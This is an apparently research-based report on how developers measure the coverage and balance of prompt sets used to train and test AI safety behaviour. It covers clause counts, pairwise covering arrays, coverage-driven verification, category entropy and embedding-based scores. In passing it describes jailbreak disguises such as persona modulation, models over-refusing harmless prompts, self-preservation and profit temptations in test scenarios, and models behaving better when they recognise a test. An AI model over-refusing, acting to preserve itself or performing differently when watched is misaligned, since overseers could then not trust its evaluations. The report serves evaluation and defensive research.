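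Exceptions within a clause need their own count. Suppose the home address clause lets a company's chatbot read a customer's address back to that customer after an identity check. The developer needs prompts that cover ordinary requests for someone's address, requests from verified customers, and near misses, such as a request from a customer's spouse. Xie and colleagues list a permission as a separate rule but keep a narrowing condition inside the rule it narrows, so clause coverage can be complete even if no prompt tests the condition.

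### Pairwise coverage

Software testers have a similar problem with combinations of settings. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 meters and its flow rate was below 2.2 liters per minute. Tests that varied one setting at a time could easily miss this failure. Pairwise testing requires every value of each setting to appear at least once with every value of every other setting.

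To use it on a prompt set, a developer describes each prompt by a few dimensions. Suppose there are five, with four values each: policy section, source of the instruction, format, language, and how the clauses relate. In the last dimension, a single clause applies, an exception applies, a request narrowly misses an exception, or two clauses conflict. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but these 16 prompts contain every pair of values:

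| Section | From the user | From the developer | From a document | From a tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Question, English, conflict | Long chat, Portuguese, single clause | Role-play, Hindi, exception | Agent task, Arabic, near miss |
| Fraud | Long chat, Hindi, near miss | Question, Arabic, exception | Agent task, English, single clause | Role-play, Portuguese, conflict |
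| Self-harm | Role-play, Arabic, single clause | Agent task, Hindi, conflict | Question, Portuguese, near miss | Long chat, English, exception |
| Privacy | Agent task, Portuguese, exception | Role-play, English, near miss | Long chat, Arabic, conflict | Question, Hindi, single clause |

Five dimensions make 10 pairs of dimensions, each with 16 pairs of values, or 160 in all. Each prompt contains 10 of these value pairs, and the table contains each one exactly once. Covering them all takes at least 16 prompts, because sections and sources alone make 16 pairs and each prompt contains only one of those. Testers call a set that contains every pair a covering array. Some combinations may be impossible, and the method can leave them out. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 34 valid configurations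 in which nine tests contain every valid pair.

The 16 prompts contain only 160 of the 640 possible triples. One missing triple is a conflict in an agent task where the instruction comes from a tool output, much like the incident at OpenAI. The table includes a role-play conflict involving a tool output and an agent-task conflict where the instruction comes from the developer. A prompt set could therefore have 100% pairwise coverage and still lack the combination that caused the failure.

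Missing triples are a limited problem in ordinary software. Earlier studies cited by Qin and colleagues found that pairwise tests could detect over 70% of faults, and tests of every triple about 90%. The US standards agency NIST reports that, in several studies, testing combinations of four to six values found every fault that exhaustive testing did, though it says this is not guaranteed. Qin and colleagues also compared 295,624 test suites for open-source projects and found that coverage of value combinations was a valid predictor of fault detection. Nobody has shown that a language model's violations follow the same pattern. A model may handle a combination correctly once and fail the next time, and one training prompt may teach it little about that combination.

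Developers can also measure the pairwise coverage of an existing prompt set. NIST recommends doing this for existing software tests, then adding tests for the missing combinations. A set with high pairwise coverage can still miss many larger combinations. NIST lists one set of spacecraft tests, developed by conventional methods, that covered 94% of pairs but only 83% of triples and 54% of five-way combinations.

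The score depends on how the developer defines the dimensions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, notes that describing an alteration to a test image by its type and strength separately allows a smaller test set than treating every version as its own value. The smaller set guarantees less, however. In the example, the developer could merge source and format into one dimension with 16 values. Pairwise coverage would then require a prompt with a conflict in an agent task with a tool output, but would take at least 64 prompts.

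*WM-Cov* (2026), a measure for self-driving simulations, combines coverage of single values and pairs:

score = α × (weighted single-dimension coverage) + (1 − α) × (pairwise coverage)

The score includes a pairwise part because driving failures often come from an interaction between context and behavior. But a combined score can hide missing pairs. In the example, four well-chosen prompts can include all 20 values but only 40 of the 160 pairs, and with α at 0.5 they would still score 62.5%. Reporting the two parts separately is more informative.

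### Choosing clauses that meet in one request

Covering arrays give every allowed combination equal priority for testing. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, instead choose combinations based on what the clauses require. Their system, COPAL, writes tests for company chatbots. A language model first rewrites each clause as a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the response it governs) and an effect (permit, prohibit, disclose, withhold, require a check first, or route the user elsewhere). For example, "Do not provide personalized medical advice" becomes a health-related trigger, a scope of medical recommendations and the effect "prohibit".

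COPAL then looks for clauses whose triggers could occur in one believable request and whose scopes concern the same content or process. It keeps combinations that fit one of four patterns. The last two columns show error rates for the best and worst of nine models:

| Pattern | What the chatbot should do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope restriction | Answer the permitted part and omit the rest | 13% | 46% |
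| Prerequisite gating | Make a required check before answering | 18% | 50% |
| Selective disclosure | Reveal some details and withhold others | 13% | 51% |
| Workflow transfer | Send the user to the right channel and stop | 22% | 53% |

COPAL attaches a "handling contract" to each request, listing what the response must include and what it must avoid. Leaving out a required item or including a forbidden one counts as an error. For example, if a customer with diabetes asks for help choosing lunch, the chatbot may describe the products but must not give personal medical advice. A blanket refusal would therefore fail, as would an answer that includes such advice.

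Liu and colleagues generated policies for 30 fictional companies, with 882 rules in all. COPAL found 232 workable combinations and produced 900 requests. Across the nine models, 33.1% of responses broke the contract. For five models, the researchers also rewrote each request so that only one clause applied at a time. Error rates were between 2.4% and 4.2% on these versions, compared with 15.9% to 49.3% on the originals. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the shortest and longest requests had similar error rates. Requests involving several clauses that didn't interact had an error rate of only 1.33%.

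The size of the gap depends heavily on how the requests are written. COPAL instructs its generator to write requests that lead the chatbot to follow one clause and miss another. On two models, the full system produced an error rate of 31.9%, compared with 10.7% when the generator received the same kind of clause combinations but no specific mistake to target. A prompt can therefore involve two clauses and still be easy, so a developer who counts pairs should also check whether the prompts target mistakes that a model is likely to make.

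Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use. They had people label 1,000 exchanges with one company's chatbots. Nearly half involved more than one policy, and 29.0% of those had errors, compared with 9.4% of exchanges involving a single policy. The requests involving several policies might also have been harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining policies.

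The COPAL experiments measured how well models follow a policy they can see, and did not train models on combinations of clauses. In context distillation, the teacher also answers with the policy in view, so it may demonstrate the wrong responses even when the prompt set contains the right combinations. Filtering won't necessarily remove those responses. On 200 human-labeled responses, a judge with the full policy missed 74% of the errors. The same judge missed 30% with the handling contract, so the 33.1% figure is probably too low. Writing a contract for each difficult training prompt would make filtering more reliable.

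COPAL's four patterns account for 95.1% of the combinations that Liu and colleagues accepted during development, but they also leave out some cases that matter here. The remaining labels included exceptions and questions of authority, and the researchers excluded any remaining label from the main benchmark unless they could express it through a clause's trigger or scope. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about failures like the one at OpenAI.

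### Coverage-driven verification

Coverage-driven verification is a method from chip design that engineers later applied to self-driving cars. Hollander, who helped originate it, describes it in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) as systematically sampling the situations a system might face, checking its behavior in each, and tracking which ones the tests have covered. In another Foretellix post, he proposes using it to extend the training that Kutasov and colleagues describe in *Teaching Claude Why*.

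The developer starts with a map of dimensions and divides it into cells, usually by crossing two dimensions at a time. Within each cell, the developer generates many scenarios and picks the values of all other dimensions at random. Hollander gives this illustration, in which coverage is the number of tests run relative to the number expected:

| Model's role | Temptation | Failure rate | Coverage |
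|---|---|---|---|
| AI chief executive | Profit | 0.5% | 23% |
| AI researcher | Reputation | 5.2% | 95% |
| AI assistant | Self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |

The first cell has the lowest failure rate, but it also has the fewest tests relative to plan. If the true rate is 0.5%, a developer needs 200 tests to see one failure on average. That comes to 3,200 tests for the 16 cells made by crossing two of the dimensions in the earlier example, and 204,800 for all 1,024 combinations, so leaving most dimensions to chance reduces the number of tests needed.

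A broad cell can hide a small area where the model always fails. The cell for conflicts involving tool outputs contains 64 combinations of section, format and language. If the model fails on every agent task and nothing else, the cell's failure rate will be about 25%, and the developer will probably notice and split the cell by format. If it fails only on Arabic agent tasks about privacy, the rate will be about 1.6%, which is easy to overlook.

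The same map guides both training and testing:

1. The developer writes a few training examples for each cell and trains the model.
2. The developer tests the model and records a failure rate for each cell.
3. For weak cells, the developer adds training data about the whole problem area, then retests with scenarios that the model has not seen.
4. After further reinforcement learning, the developer tests every cell again, because the new training may have weakened earlier behavior.
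5. The developer repairs any cells that have become worse, if necessary by returning to an earlier version of the model and repeating the reinforcement learning.
6. The developer decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

For the benchmark incident, Foretellix proposes a map that varies the source of the instruction, the type of conflict, whether the action is reversible, and how far into the task the conflict occurs. The tests would also record features of the model's behavior, such as whether it mentions what it is doing. AI developers already find failures, retrain and retest. Hollander adds an explicit map, which lets developers look for related failures and record what they have never tested.

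Hollander calls the proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result". He is confident about the method's value for cars, but his case for alignment training rests on analogy. He also says developers don't know the right dimensions in advance. In one of his examples, a stationary delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing, because nobody had thought to specify that a robot doing nothing could be dangerous. A coverage map has no cell for a problem nobody has imagined, although random tests may expose it. For a model that runs a business over many months, even listing the relevant dimensions may be impractical.

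The method is also less useful against adversaries. An average failure rate of 1.6% may look acceptable if requests arrive at random, but an attacker who finds the one combination that always fails can use it every time. Measured failure rates also don't describe a model's behavior in use if it recognizes tests and behaves better during them. Hollander suggests making tests harder to distinguish from real use, but he does not expect this to work against a sufficiently capable model that is already misaligned.

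## Does it matter how prompts are balanced across categories?

Category balance describes how a prompt set divides among broad categories, such as the sections of a policy or the kinds of harm in a standard list. It is a coarser measure than counts of clauses or pairs, but it is easy to take because each prompt needs only one label from a short list. Experiments suggest that spreading prompts across categories makes models somewhat safer, though often by less than adding more examples or choosing better responses.

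### Measuring balance

Let p_k be the share of prompts in category k. The usual measure of balance is entropy:

H = − sum over k of p_k ln p_k

Entropy is zero when every prompt is in one category, and it is highest when all the shares are equal. The number is easier to interpret as e^H, the effective number of categories. This is how many equally common categories would have the same entropy. In the example policy, the four sections have 60%, 25%, 12% and 3% of the prompts:

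H = 0.3065 + 0.3466 + 0.2544 + 0.1052 = 1.0127, and e^1.0127 ≈ 2.75

The set is therefore about as varied as one spread evenly over 2.75 sections, although the policy has four. The same calculation on the prompts per clause gives 8.9 effective clauses out of 20, even though 16 clauses have at least one prompt.

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini sort seven sets of harmful prompts into 100 kinds of malicious intent, then used entropy to compare how evenly each set was spread across them. Their figures, evidently in bits, are equivalent to an even spread across 34 to 47 kinds for the six existing sets and 74 for the set they generated.

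The effective number doesn't depend on which categories have the most prompts. If the example had 600 privacy prompts and 30 cyber prompts instead, it would still score 2.75. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the set. If the original example were scaled up to 100,000 prompts, the score would stay the same, but the privacy section would have 3,000 prompts instead of 30, which might be plenty.

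### Choosing a target mix

A developer who has a particular mix in mind can measure the distance from it. If q_k is the target share for category k, then

distance = ½ × sum over k of |p_k − q_k|

Imbalance can be measured as the share of prompts that would have to change category to match a target distribution. The target could be equal shares, the mix of requests in deployment, or one that gives more prompts to the policy sections where a violation would do the most harm.

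Suppose that 10% of relevant requests in deployment concern cyber offense, 35% fraud, 15% self-harm and 40% privacy. Suppose also that the developer's severity target is 50%, 10%, 35% and 5%. The table compares the current prompt set with two alternatives:

| Prompt set | Cyber, fraud, self-harm, privacy (%) | Distance from equal shares | Distance from deployment mix | Distance from severity mix |
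|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60, 25, 12, 3 | 35% | 50% | 25% |
| Evened out | 30, 25, 20, 25 | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| Sampled from user logs | 15, 35, 10, 40 | 25% | 5% | 60% |

A different set is best for each target. The current set is the best of the three for the severity mix and the worst for the other two targets. The number of prompts a section needs also depends on the target. For fraud, the current set has the right number for equal shares, 100 too few for the deployment mix and 150 too many for the severity mix.

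Ideally, a developer would add prompts where they prevent the most harm. That depends on how often a type of request occurs, how bad a violation would be, and how much each extra prompt lowers the violation rate. Developers can estimate the first two, but there is little evidence on the third. Giving each category an equal share of prompts requires none of these estimates, but the resulting balance, like clause coverage, depends on how the developer divides up the policy. For example, splitting the cyber section of a four-section policy in two would raise the target share of cyber prompts from 25% to 40%.

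Prompt sets are often uneven. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), requests for help with illicit activity, one of four categories, make up more than half of the safety-related prompts. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a more deliberate mix for training a guard model, a classifier that screens text for harm. Its developers aimed for 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline examples. They also limited the most common of nine risk categories while keeping rare ones they considered important in deployment. This balancing removed 28% of the examples that had passed earlier filters, leaving about 812,000.

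### Category spread compared with refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its earlier safety training, and mixing in safety examples reduces the damage. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) examines which safety examples work best. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. They gave it 700 harmful prompts from 14 categories, and a scoring model rated the responses from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

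| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Spread evenly over categories | Spread evenly, refusals of harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The number of examples has by far the largest effect. With 150 randomly chosen examples, the score falls by 0.89. Spreading them evenly over categories lowers it by another 0.16, and using only refusals lowers it by 0.13 more. With 100 examples, these two steps lower it by 0.02 and 0.23. Many of these gaps are within the margin of error, and with 500 or more examples, how they are chosen makes little difference.

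The abstract reports a larger effect, a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% from 0.05% more data. The 41% matches a harmfulness score of 1.39 with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. That score came from choosing refusals by their similarity to known examples of each category. Choosing 100 examples at random gave a 22% reduction. With 150 examples, the similarity method's score rose to 1.44, so part of the 41% was probably luck.

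The table has no column for refusals chosen without regard to category, so it doesn't show how well those refusals work alone. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues added 50 random examples of one type at a time, and refusals of harmful requests worked best. But the pool also contains harmless requests, such as one about how to cook something. Selecting refusals of harmful requests removes these, so some of the benefit may come from having more relevant prompts.

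### Training on a few categories or many

Wu and colleagues tested a much larger difference in balance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on prompts of similar length from either two harm categories or all 14. Both versions were safer than the original model. The version trained on two categories was slightly safer than the other on those two and less safe on the rest. The test prompts came from the same generated dataset as the training prompts, so the result may not carry over to requests written by people.

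*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests why spreading prompts across categories might help. It separates models' internal signal for each harm category into a part shared with harm in general and a part specific to the category. Changing the specific part affected whether a model judged a request harmful and whether it refused, so training on only a few categories might not be enough.

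*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares rare categories, which each had less than 5% of the training prompts, with the others. The rare categories together made up 14% of training prompts but 39% of test prompts. Their harmful response rate was 29.7%, compared with 16.5% in the others. A curriculum, which presents training examples in a planned order, reduced the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. Both rates fell by about three-quarters, so the rate in rare categories was still about 1.7 times the rate in the others. Rare categories may also be harder for reasons unrelated to their share of the training data.

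Adding prompts to a category can be efficient when the developer already knows that category is weak. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for AI agents, notes that most agent guard models do worse than conventional guard models on openly harmful requests, probably because their training data has too few of them. Adding more raised the model's F1, a score that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, by 7.8 points on a test of openly harmful requests. Its F1 on another test fell by only 0.2 points.

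### Quality and diversity in STAR-1

*STAR-1* built category balance into its selection process. It collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered each request after being given the policy for its category. GPT-4o then scored the answers for safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three.

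To choose the final 1,000, the researchers gave each remaining example a discard score:

discard score = (share of examples from the same source) × (share of examples in the same category)

They repeatedly removed the example with the highest score. An example scored zero if its source or category had a below-average share, which protected small categories. The final set was more even than the original, but not perfectly even, because some categories had few answers with full marks.

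The researchers then trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on this set and on several alternatives:

| Training set | Average safe response rate |
|---|---|
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 92% |
| 1,000 examples with an average quality score of 7.7 out of 10 | 80% |
| 1,000 examples from SafeChain, another set with safety reasoning | 67% |
| All 40,000 SafeChain examples | 71% |

These results are good evidence for strict quality filtering, since 1,000 high-scoring examples beat 40,000 from another source. None of the comparisons isolates the balancing step, so they don't show whether it helped. A direct test would compare the balanced 1,000 with 1,000 examples drawn at random from the 2,368.

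The researchers did test a different kind of balance, between harmful and harmless requests. They left out anything harmless or disputed, so all 1,000 examples are harmful requests. Models trained on them often refused safe requests in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Checking the share of prompts in each category would not have revealed this problem. Adding 915 harmless variants of the training prompts raised the average score for answering safe requests from 68.9% to 78.1% across two models, but the safe response rate on harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

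Balancing a set by removing prompts can also reduce clause coverage. Suppose the developer in the running example removes prompts at random until each section has 30. The effective number of sections rises from 2.75 to 4, but only 120 prompts remain. Clause coverage falls from 80% to about 68% on average, because clauses with few prompts often lose all of them. Clause 5, for example, has 7 of the 600 cyber prompts, and random removal has about a 70% chance of deleting all 7.

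### Wording and jailbreak tactics

Prompts within a category can also vary in vocabulary and in jailbreak tactics, and Wu and colleagues looked at both. To test vocabulary, they trained models on three sets of 3,000 prompts and measured how often each model gave an extremely harmful response to prompts from the AdvBench benchmark. The rate was 14% after training on an ordinary sample of their data, 23% after training on the most repetitive prompts, and 27% after training on versions rewritten in simpler words.

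For jailbreaks, the researchers made training sets by disguising the same group of harmful requests in different ways. For one set, they rewrote every request in the past tense, and for another they used a mixture of six methods. They then tested the models on AdvBench prompts disguised by persona modulation, which adapts a request to a particular role, such as a cybersecurity engineer. The untrained model gave extremely harmful responses to 44% of these prompts, the model trained only on past-tense requests to 49%, and the model trained on the mixture to 9%.

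Category balance can't explain this gap, because the training sets had the same underlying requests. But tactic variety may not explain all of it either. Persona modulation was one of the six methods in the mixture, so the model trained on the mixture had practice with the tactic used in the test. The mixture also included only disguised requests that had gotten past Llama 3.1 8B's defenses, which probably made it a harder training set.

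### Prompts collected and examples kept

All these measures can change after a developer has chosen the prompts, because a prompt drops out if none of the teacher's responses passes the filter. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted a model to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. The model, Qwen3-8B, wrote its own refusals under an instruction to refuse, and a guard model checked them. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of the 40,293 harmful prompts (19.9%) had no acceptable refusal. The researchers point out that these may be the hardest prompts, which a developer would least want to lose.

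Filtering can also remove a larger share of examples from some policy sections than from others. In the running example, suppose the teacher's responses pass the filter for 95% of cyber prompts, 90% of fraud prompts, 70% of self-harm prompts and 50% of privacy prompts. The developer keeps 894 of the 1,000 examples, but the privacy section shrinks from 30 to 15 and the effective number of sections drops from 2.75 to 2.52. Filtering can even remove every example for a single clause. If the teacher always misreads clause 15, all three of its prompts drop out, but a table of collected prompts still shows the clause as covered.

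Developers should calculate coverage for both the prompts they collected and the examples they kept. A large drop in coverage of one clause between the two sets suggests that the teacher can't follow the clause reliably, that the judge misapplies it, or that it is unclear.

López-Ávila and colleagues tried three ways to recover the missing prompts:

| Repair | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Graft | Attach a general refusal that the model wrote for another prompt | Every prompt has a refusal, but the borrowed ones don't address the specific request |
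| Escalate | Try again, with stronger instructions to refuse if necessary | 79 prompts, or 0.2%, still have no acceptable refusal |
| Escalate and graft | Try again, then attach general refusals to any prompts that still lack one | Every prompt has a refusal, and fewer of them are borrowed |

The researchers don't rank the three, and their results depend heavily on the harmless examples in the training set. When another model answered the harmless examples, grafting raised the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 15.2% to 25.2%. When Qwen3-8B answered them itself and the guard model checked its answers, the rate was 5.2% without grafting and 4.4% with it. Runs with different random seeds varied by up to 8 points on this benchmark, so the drop from 5.2% to 4.4% means little.

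Recovering nearly all the harmful prompts also did not limit unnecessary refusals. After training on the escalated refusals alone, the model refused 84.8% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.5%. Its rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it refused 74% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 2%, probably because every training example was a refusal.

The most effective way to reduce refusals of harmless prompts close to the boundary was to add harmless prompts on the same subjects. For example, a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy is harmless, while a request to argue that its enforcement was malicious is forbidden. Adding 4,986 such harmless prompts lowered the refusal rate on similar harmless test prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. The refusal rate on their harmful counterparts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. These results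 support counting permitted and forbidden prompts separately for each clause, as two-sided coverage does.

Harmless prompts can also be unbalanced. The researchers also generated 11,955 harmless prompts of 18 types that look dangerous, such as figures of speech and questions about fictional crimes. Seven types account for 92% of them, and the effective number of types is 8.3. Filtering removed less than 2% of the prompts, so nearly all of the imbalance came from generation. A developer who only compared the prompts before and after filtering would miss it.

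### Categories with no positive examples

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that finds the relevant policy in a tree of 73 and then classifies an agent's action under it. Of its 377,930 training records, 56% concern content moderation, 20% cybersecurity, 16% legal compliance and 8% privacy. That gives 3.1 effective domains out of four, a better score than the running example's. However, 172 category entries in 41 of the 73 policies have no positive example. The model can output these labels, but Hu and colleagues consider its ability to use them unproven.

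Content moderation supplied more than half of Jev-Guard's training records, but the model wrongly marked 54% of the domain's safe test content as unsafe, while missing only 2% of the unsafe content. A domain's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to how well the model recognizes both safe and unsafe content in that domain. Jev-Guard reads the relevant policy each time it classifies something, so these results don't show how a model trained by context distillation would behave on the same categories.

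When combining datasets, Hu and colleagues treat a category as unknown rather than absent for records from a source that never labeled it. A coverage table should make the same distinction. For example, a developer might combine a fraud dataset that has no privacy labels with a set of prompts labeled for every clause. Some of the fraud prompts may ask for a victim's home address, so recording them all as irrelevant to clause 16 would understate coverage of that clause. Marking those cells as unchecked lets the developer see which prompts still need labels.

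## What do embeddings and clusters show about coverage?

Counting prompts by clause or category requires labels, which take work to assign and are sometimes wrong. Embeddings let a developer compare prompts without labeling them. They can reveal near-duplicates and missing topics, but they don't reliably show which clause applies to a prompt or whether that clause permits the request.

### From prompts to distances

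Each embedding is a vector of fixed length. MiniLM, a small embedding model that several of the studies below use, produces 384 numbers for each text. After scaling every vector to length 1, a developer compares prompts x and y like this:

cosine similarity = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

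Suppose an embedding had just four numbers, for how much a prompt concerns cyber offense, fraud, self-harm and privacy. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such tidy meanings.) A tiny training set contains five prompts:

| Training prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Write a keylogger | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The same request, reworded | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The same request, reworded again | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
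| Write a fake bank email that installs a keylogger | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) |
| Find this woman's home address | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The developer compares it with a reference set, a collection of requests that the training prompts ought to resemble:

| Reference prompt | Embedding | Distance to nearest training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware | (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0) | 0.04 |
| Write a fake investment pitch | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.20 |
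| What data does my bank hold about me? | (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| I want to stop hurting myself | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.00 |

### Three measures

Nearest-neighbor coverage is the share of the reference set that lies within a chosen distance t of some training prompt:

coverage(t) = (number of reference prompts whose nearest training prompt is within t) / (number of reference prompts)

In the example, coverage is 25% at a threshold of 0.1, 50% at 0.3 and 75% at 0.4. At 0.4, the question about bank data counts as covered, but its nearest training prompt is the fake bank email.

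For cluster occupancy, the developer first divides the reference set into C clusters. The usual method is k-means, which finds C central points and assigns each text to the nearest one. The developer then assigns the training prompts to the same clusters:

occupancy(m) = (number of clusters with at least m training prompts) / C

Suppose each of the four topics has one cluster, and a cluster counts as occupied if it contains at least one training prompt. Occupancy is then 75%, because no training prompt falls in the self-harm cluster. The developer has to build the clusters from the reference set, because clusters built from the training prompts would each contain at least one of them, and occupancy would always be 100%.

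The Vendi score measures how varied a prompt set is and needs no reference set. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table K of the similarities between all n prompts. They divide it by n and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_n, which add up to 1 and describe how the prompts are distributed over independent directions in the embedding space. The score is

Vendi = exp(−sum over i of λ_i ln λ_i)

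The Vendi score is the effective number from the section on category balance, with directions in place of labeled categories. It equals 1 if all n prompts are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar. The five training prompts have eigenvalues of 0.688, 0.200, 0.112, 0 and 0, which give a Vendi score of 2.28, so they are about as varied as 2.3 completely dissimilar prompts.

Deleting the two reworded keylogger requests raises the Vendi score to 2.64 but leaves the other two measures unchanged. However, the Vendi score can't show that self-harm is missing, because the set would score the same if it had a self-harm prompt in place of the privacy one.

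The score also depends on how evenly the prompts are spread over topics. If no prompt in one section of the example policy resembled any prompt in another, the Vendi score of the 1,000 prompts would equal the effective number of sections (2.75) times a weighted average of the sections' own Vendi scores. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) derives other scores in the same family, which developers can use to change how much rare directions count. For the five training prompts, the version that counts every direction equally gives 3, while one that gives more weight to common directions gives 1.90.

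### How POLARIS handles near-duplicates

A reference set can contain many near-copies of the same request. Under plain nearest-neighbor coverage, a prompt set gets credit for every copy, and missing an unusual request costs it very little. POLARIS, the system that generates test prompts from policy rules, corrects for this with density weighting. Each reference prompt i gets a weight based on s_i, its distance to its k-th nearest neighbor within the reference set:

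w_i = s_i / (sum of s_j over all reference prompts)

weighted coverage(t) = sum of w_i over reference prompts within t of a generated prompt

Suppose a reference set has ten prompts. Eight are near-copies with s = 0.05, and two are unusual requests with s = 0.8. A prompt set that covers only the eight near-copies has 80% plain coverage but 20% weighted coverage (0.4/2.0).

POLARIS sets k at 15, so only prompts in large groups of similar prompts lose much weight. In a group of ten near-copies, each prompt's 15th-nearest neighbor lies outside the group, so the copies count almost as much as if they were unrelated. In tests with k from 1 to 30, the scores barely changed for most benchmarks. The weighting also gives more influence to prompts that are isolated because they are garbled or off-topic, so a developer should read the most heavily weighted prompts before relying on the score.

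### The effect of the threshold

The choice of threshold matters far more than the choice of k. *Inverting the Shield* reports how much of several benchmarks POLARIS's prompts cover at three cosine distances:

| Benchmark | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| HarmBench | 45% | 74% | 93% |
| AirBench | 29% | 68% | 95% |
| SOS-Bench | 9% | 54% | 95% |

The generated prompts are the same in every column, yet coverage of AirBench more than triples as the distance threshold rises. The order of the benchmarks also changes. HarmBench's coverage is five times SOS-Bench's at 0.4, but slightly lower at 0.6. A developer could therefore make SOS-Bench look well or poorly covered by choosing the threshold after seeing the results. It is better to report coverage at several distances and have people judge, at each one, whether pairs of prompts are similar enough for one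 to stand in for the other.

These are scores for test prompts, but a developer could also calculate them for training prompts. They would be most useful for finding missing topics. SOS-Bench contains questions about scientific subjects such as chemistry and medicine, which the policies POLARIS used do not emphasize. When the researchers steered the generator toward those subjects, coverage of SOS-Bench rose from 9% to 17% at a threshold of 0.4 and from 54% to 69% at 0.5. POLARIS had already reached 100% clause coverage without this change, so the gap was visible in the embeddings but not in the clause count.

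The model that writes the prompts also affects measured coverage. When the researchers replaced POLARIS's 8-billion-parameter generator with a 20-billion-parameter one and kept the same policy rules, coverage of SOS-Bench at 0.6 fell from 95% to 75%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the larger model writes more novel prompts. Distance alone can't show whether those prompts show new ways to break a rule or have strayed from its subject.

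Adding a prompt can never lower nearest-neighbor coverage, so a set of 28,660 prompts has an advantage over a set of 1,000 even if its prompts are no better. Comparisons are fairer between sets of equal size.

### Choosing a reference set and clusters

A reference set can only reveal gaps in subjects it contains. If a developer uses a benchmark of harmful requests, the score won't measure coverage of requests the policy permits. User logs contain both harmful and permitted requests, but may have few examples of rare harms or new uses, such as agent tasks.

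Cluster occupancy also depends on how many clusters there are. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) embedded prompts from five safety datasets, reduced the vectors to two dimensions and grouped them with k-means. One standard method for choosing the number of clusters gave five and another gave six. They chose six, partly because an existing list of harms had led them to expect more. A prompt set that reaches four clusters would have 80% occupancy if there were five clusters and 67% if there were six.

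The datasets were concentrated in different clusters. GretelAI's prompts were mostly about privacy, for example, while WildGuardMix had many about self-harm. But the median prompt in each of those two datasets was over 700 characters long, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three, so some of the separation may come from differences in length and format. The clusters were only moderately distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.47. This score compares each prompt's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the next nearest cluster, and is close to 1 when clusters are well separated.

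Clusters may not correspond to anything in a policy. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, a 2025 paper on generating statements for public deliberation, describes an abandoned attempt to cluster text about health care policy. The paper reports that the clusters formed around keywords and named entities, not coherent topics or arguments. A developer who clustered training prompts might similarly find one cluster about banks and another about phones, each containing prompts for several of the policy's clauses.

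*RACC* (2026) suggests measuring a test set's coverage using features inside the tested model instead of clusters of text. Its simplest score is the share of the model's safety-related features that at least one prompt activates above a minimum level. This method needs no separate embedding model, but features, like clusters, are not policy clauses, and the score would change whenever the developer trained a new model.

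### What diversity scores respond to

Diversity scores such as Vendi involve fewer choices but are harder to interpret. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of these scores in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built series of five datasets, each with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, in which only one thing changed: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how different the topics were. They then checked whether each score ranked the datasets correctly.

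No score matched the correct order perfectly. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a graph before scoring them, had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with that order, compared with 0.77 for Vendi. The average distance between pairs of texts, the most common measure in earlier work, did worse than several alternatives, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

None of the 21 scores responded to only one kind of change. A developer therefore can't tell from a higher Vendi score whether a prompt set has gained new topics or become more evenly spread over the ones it had. In the small example, deleting prompts raised the score from 2.28 to 2.64.

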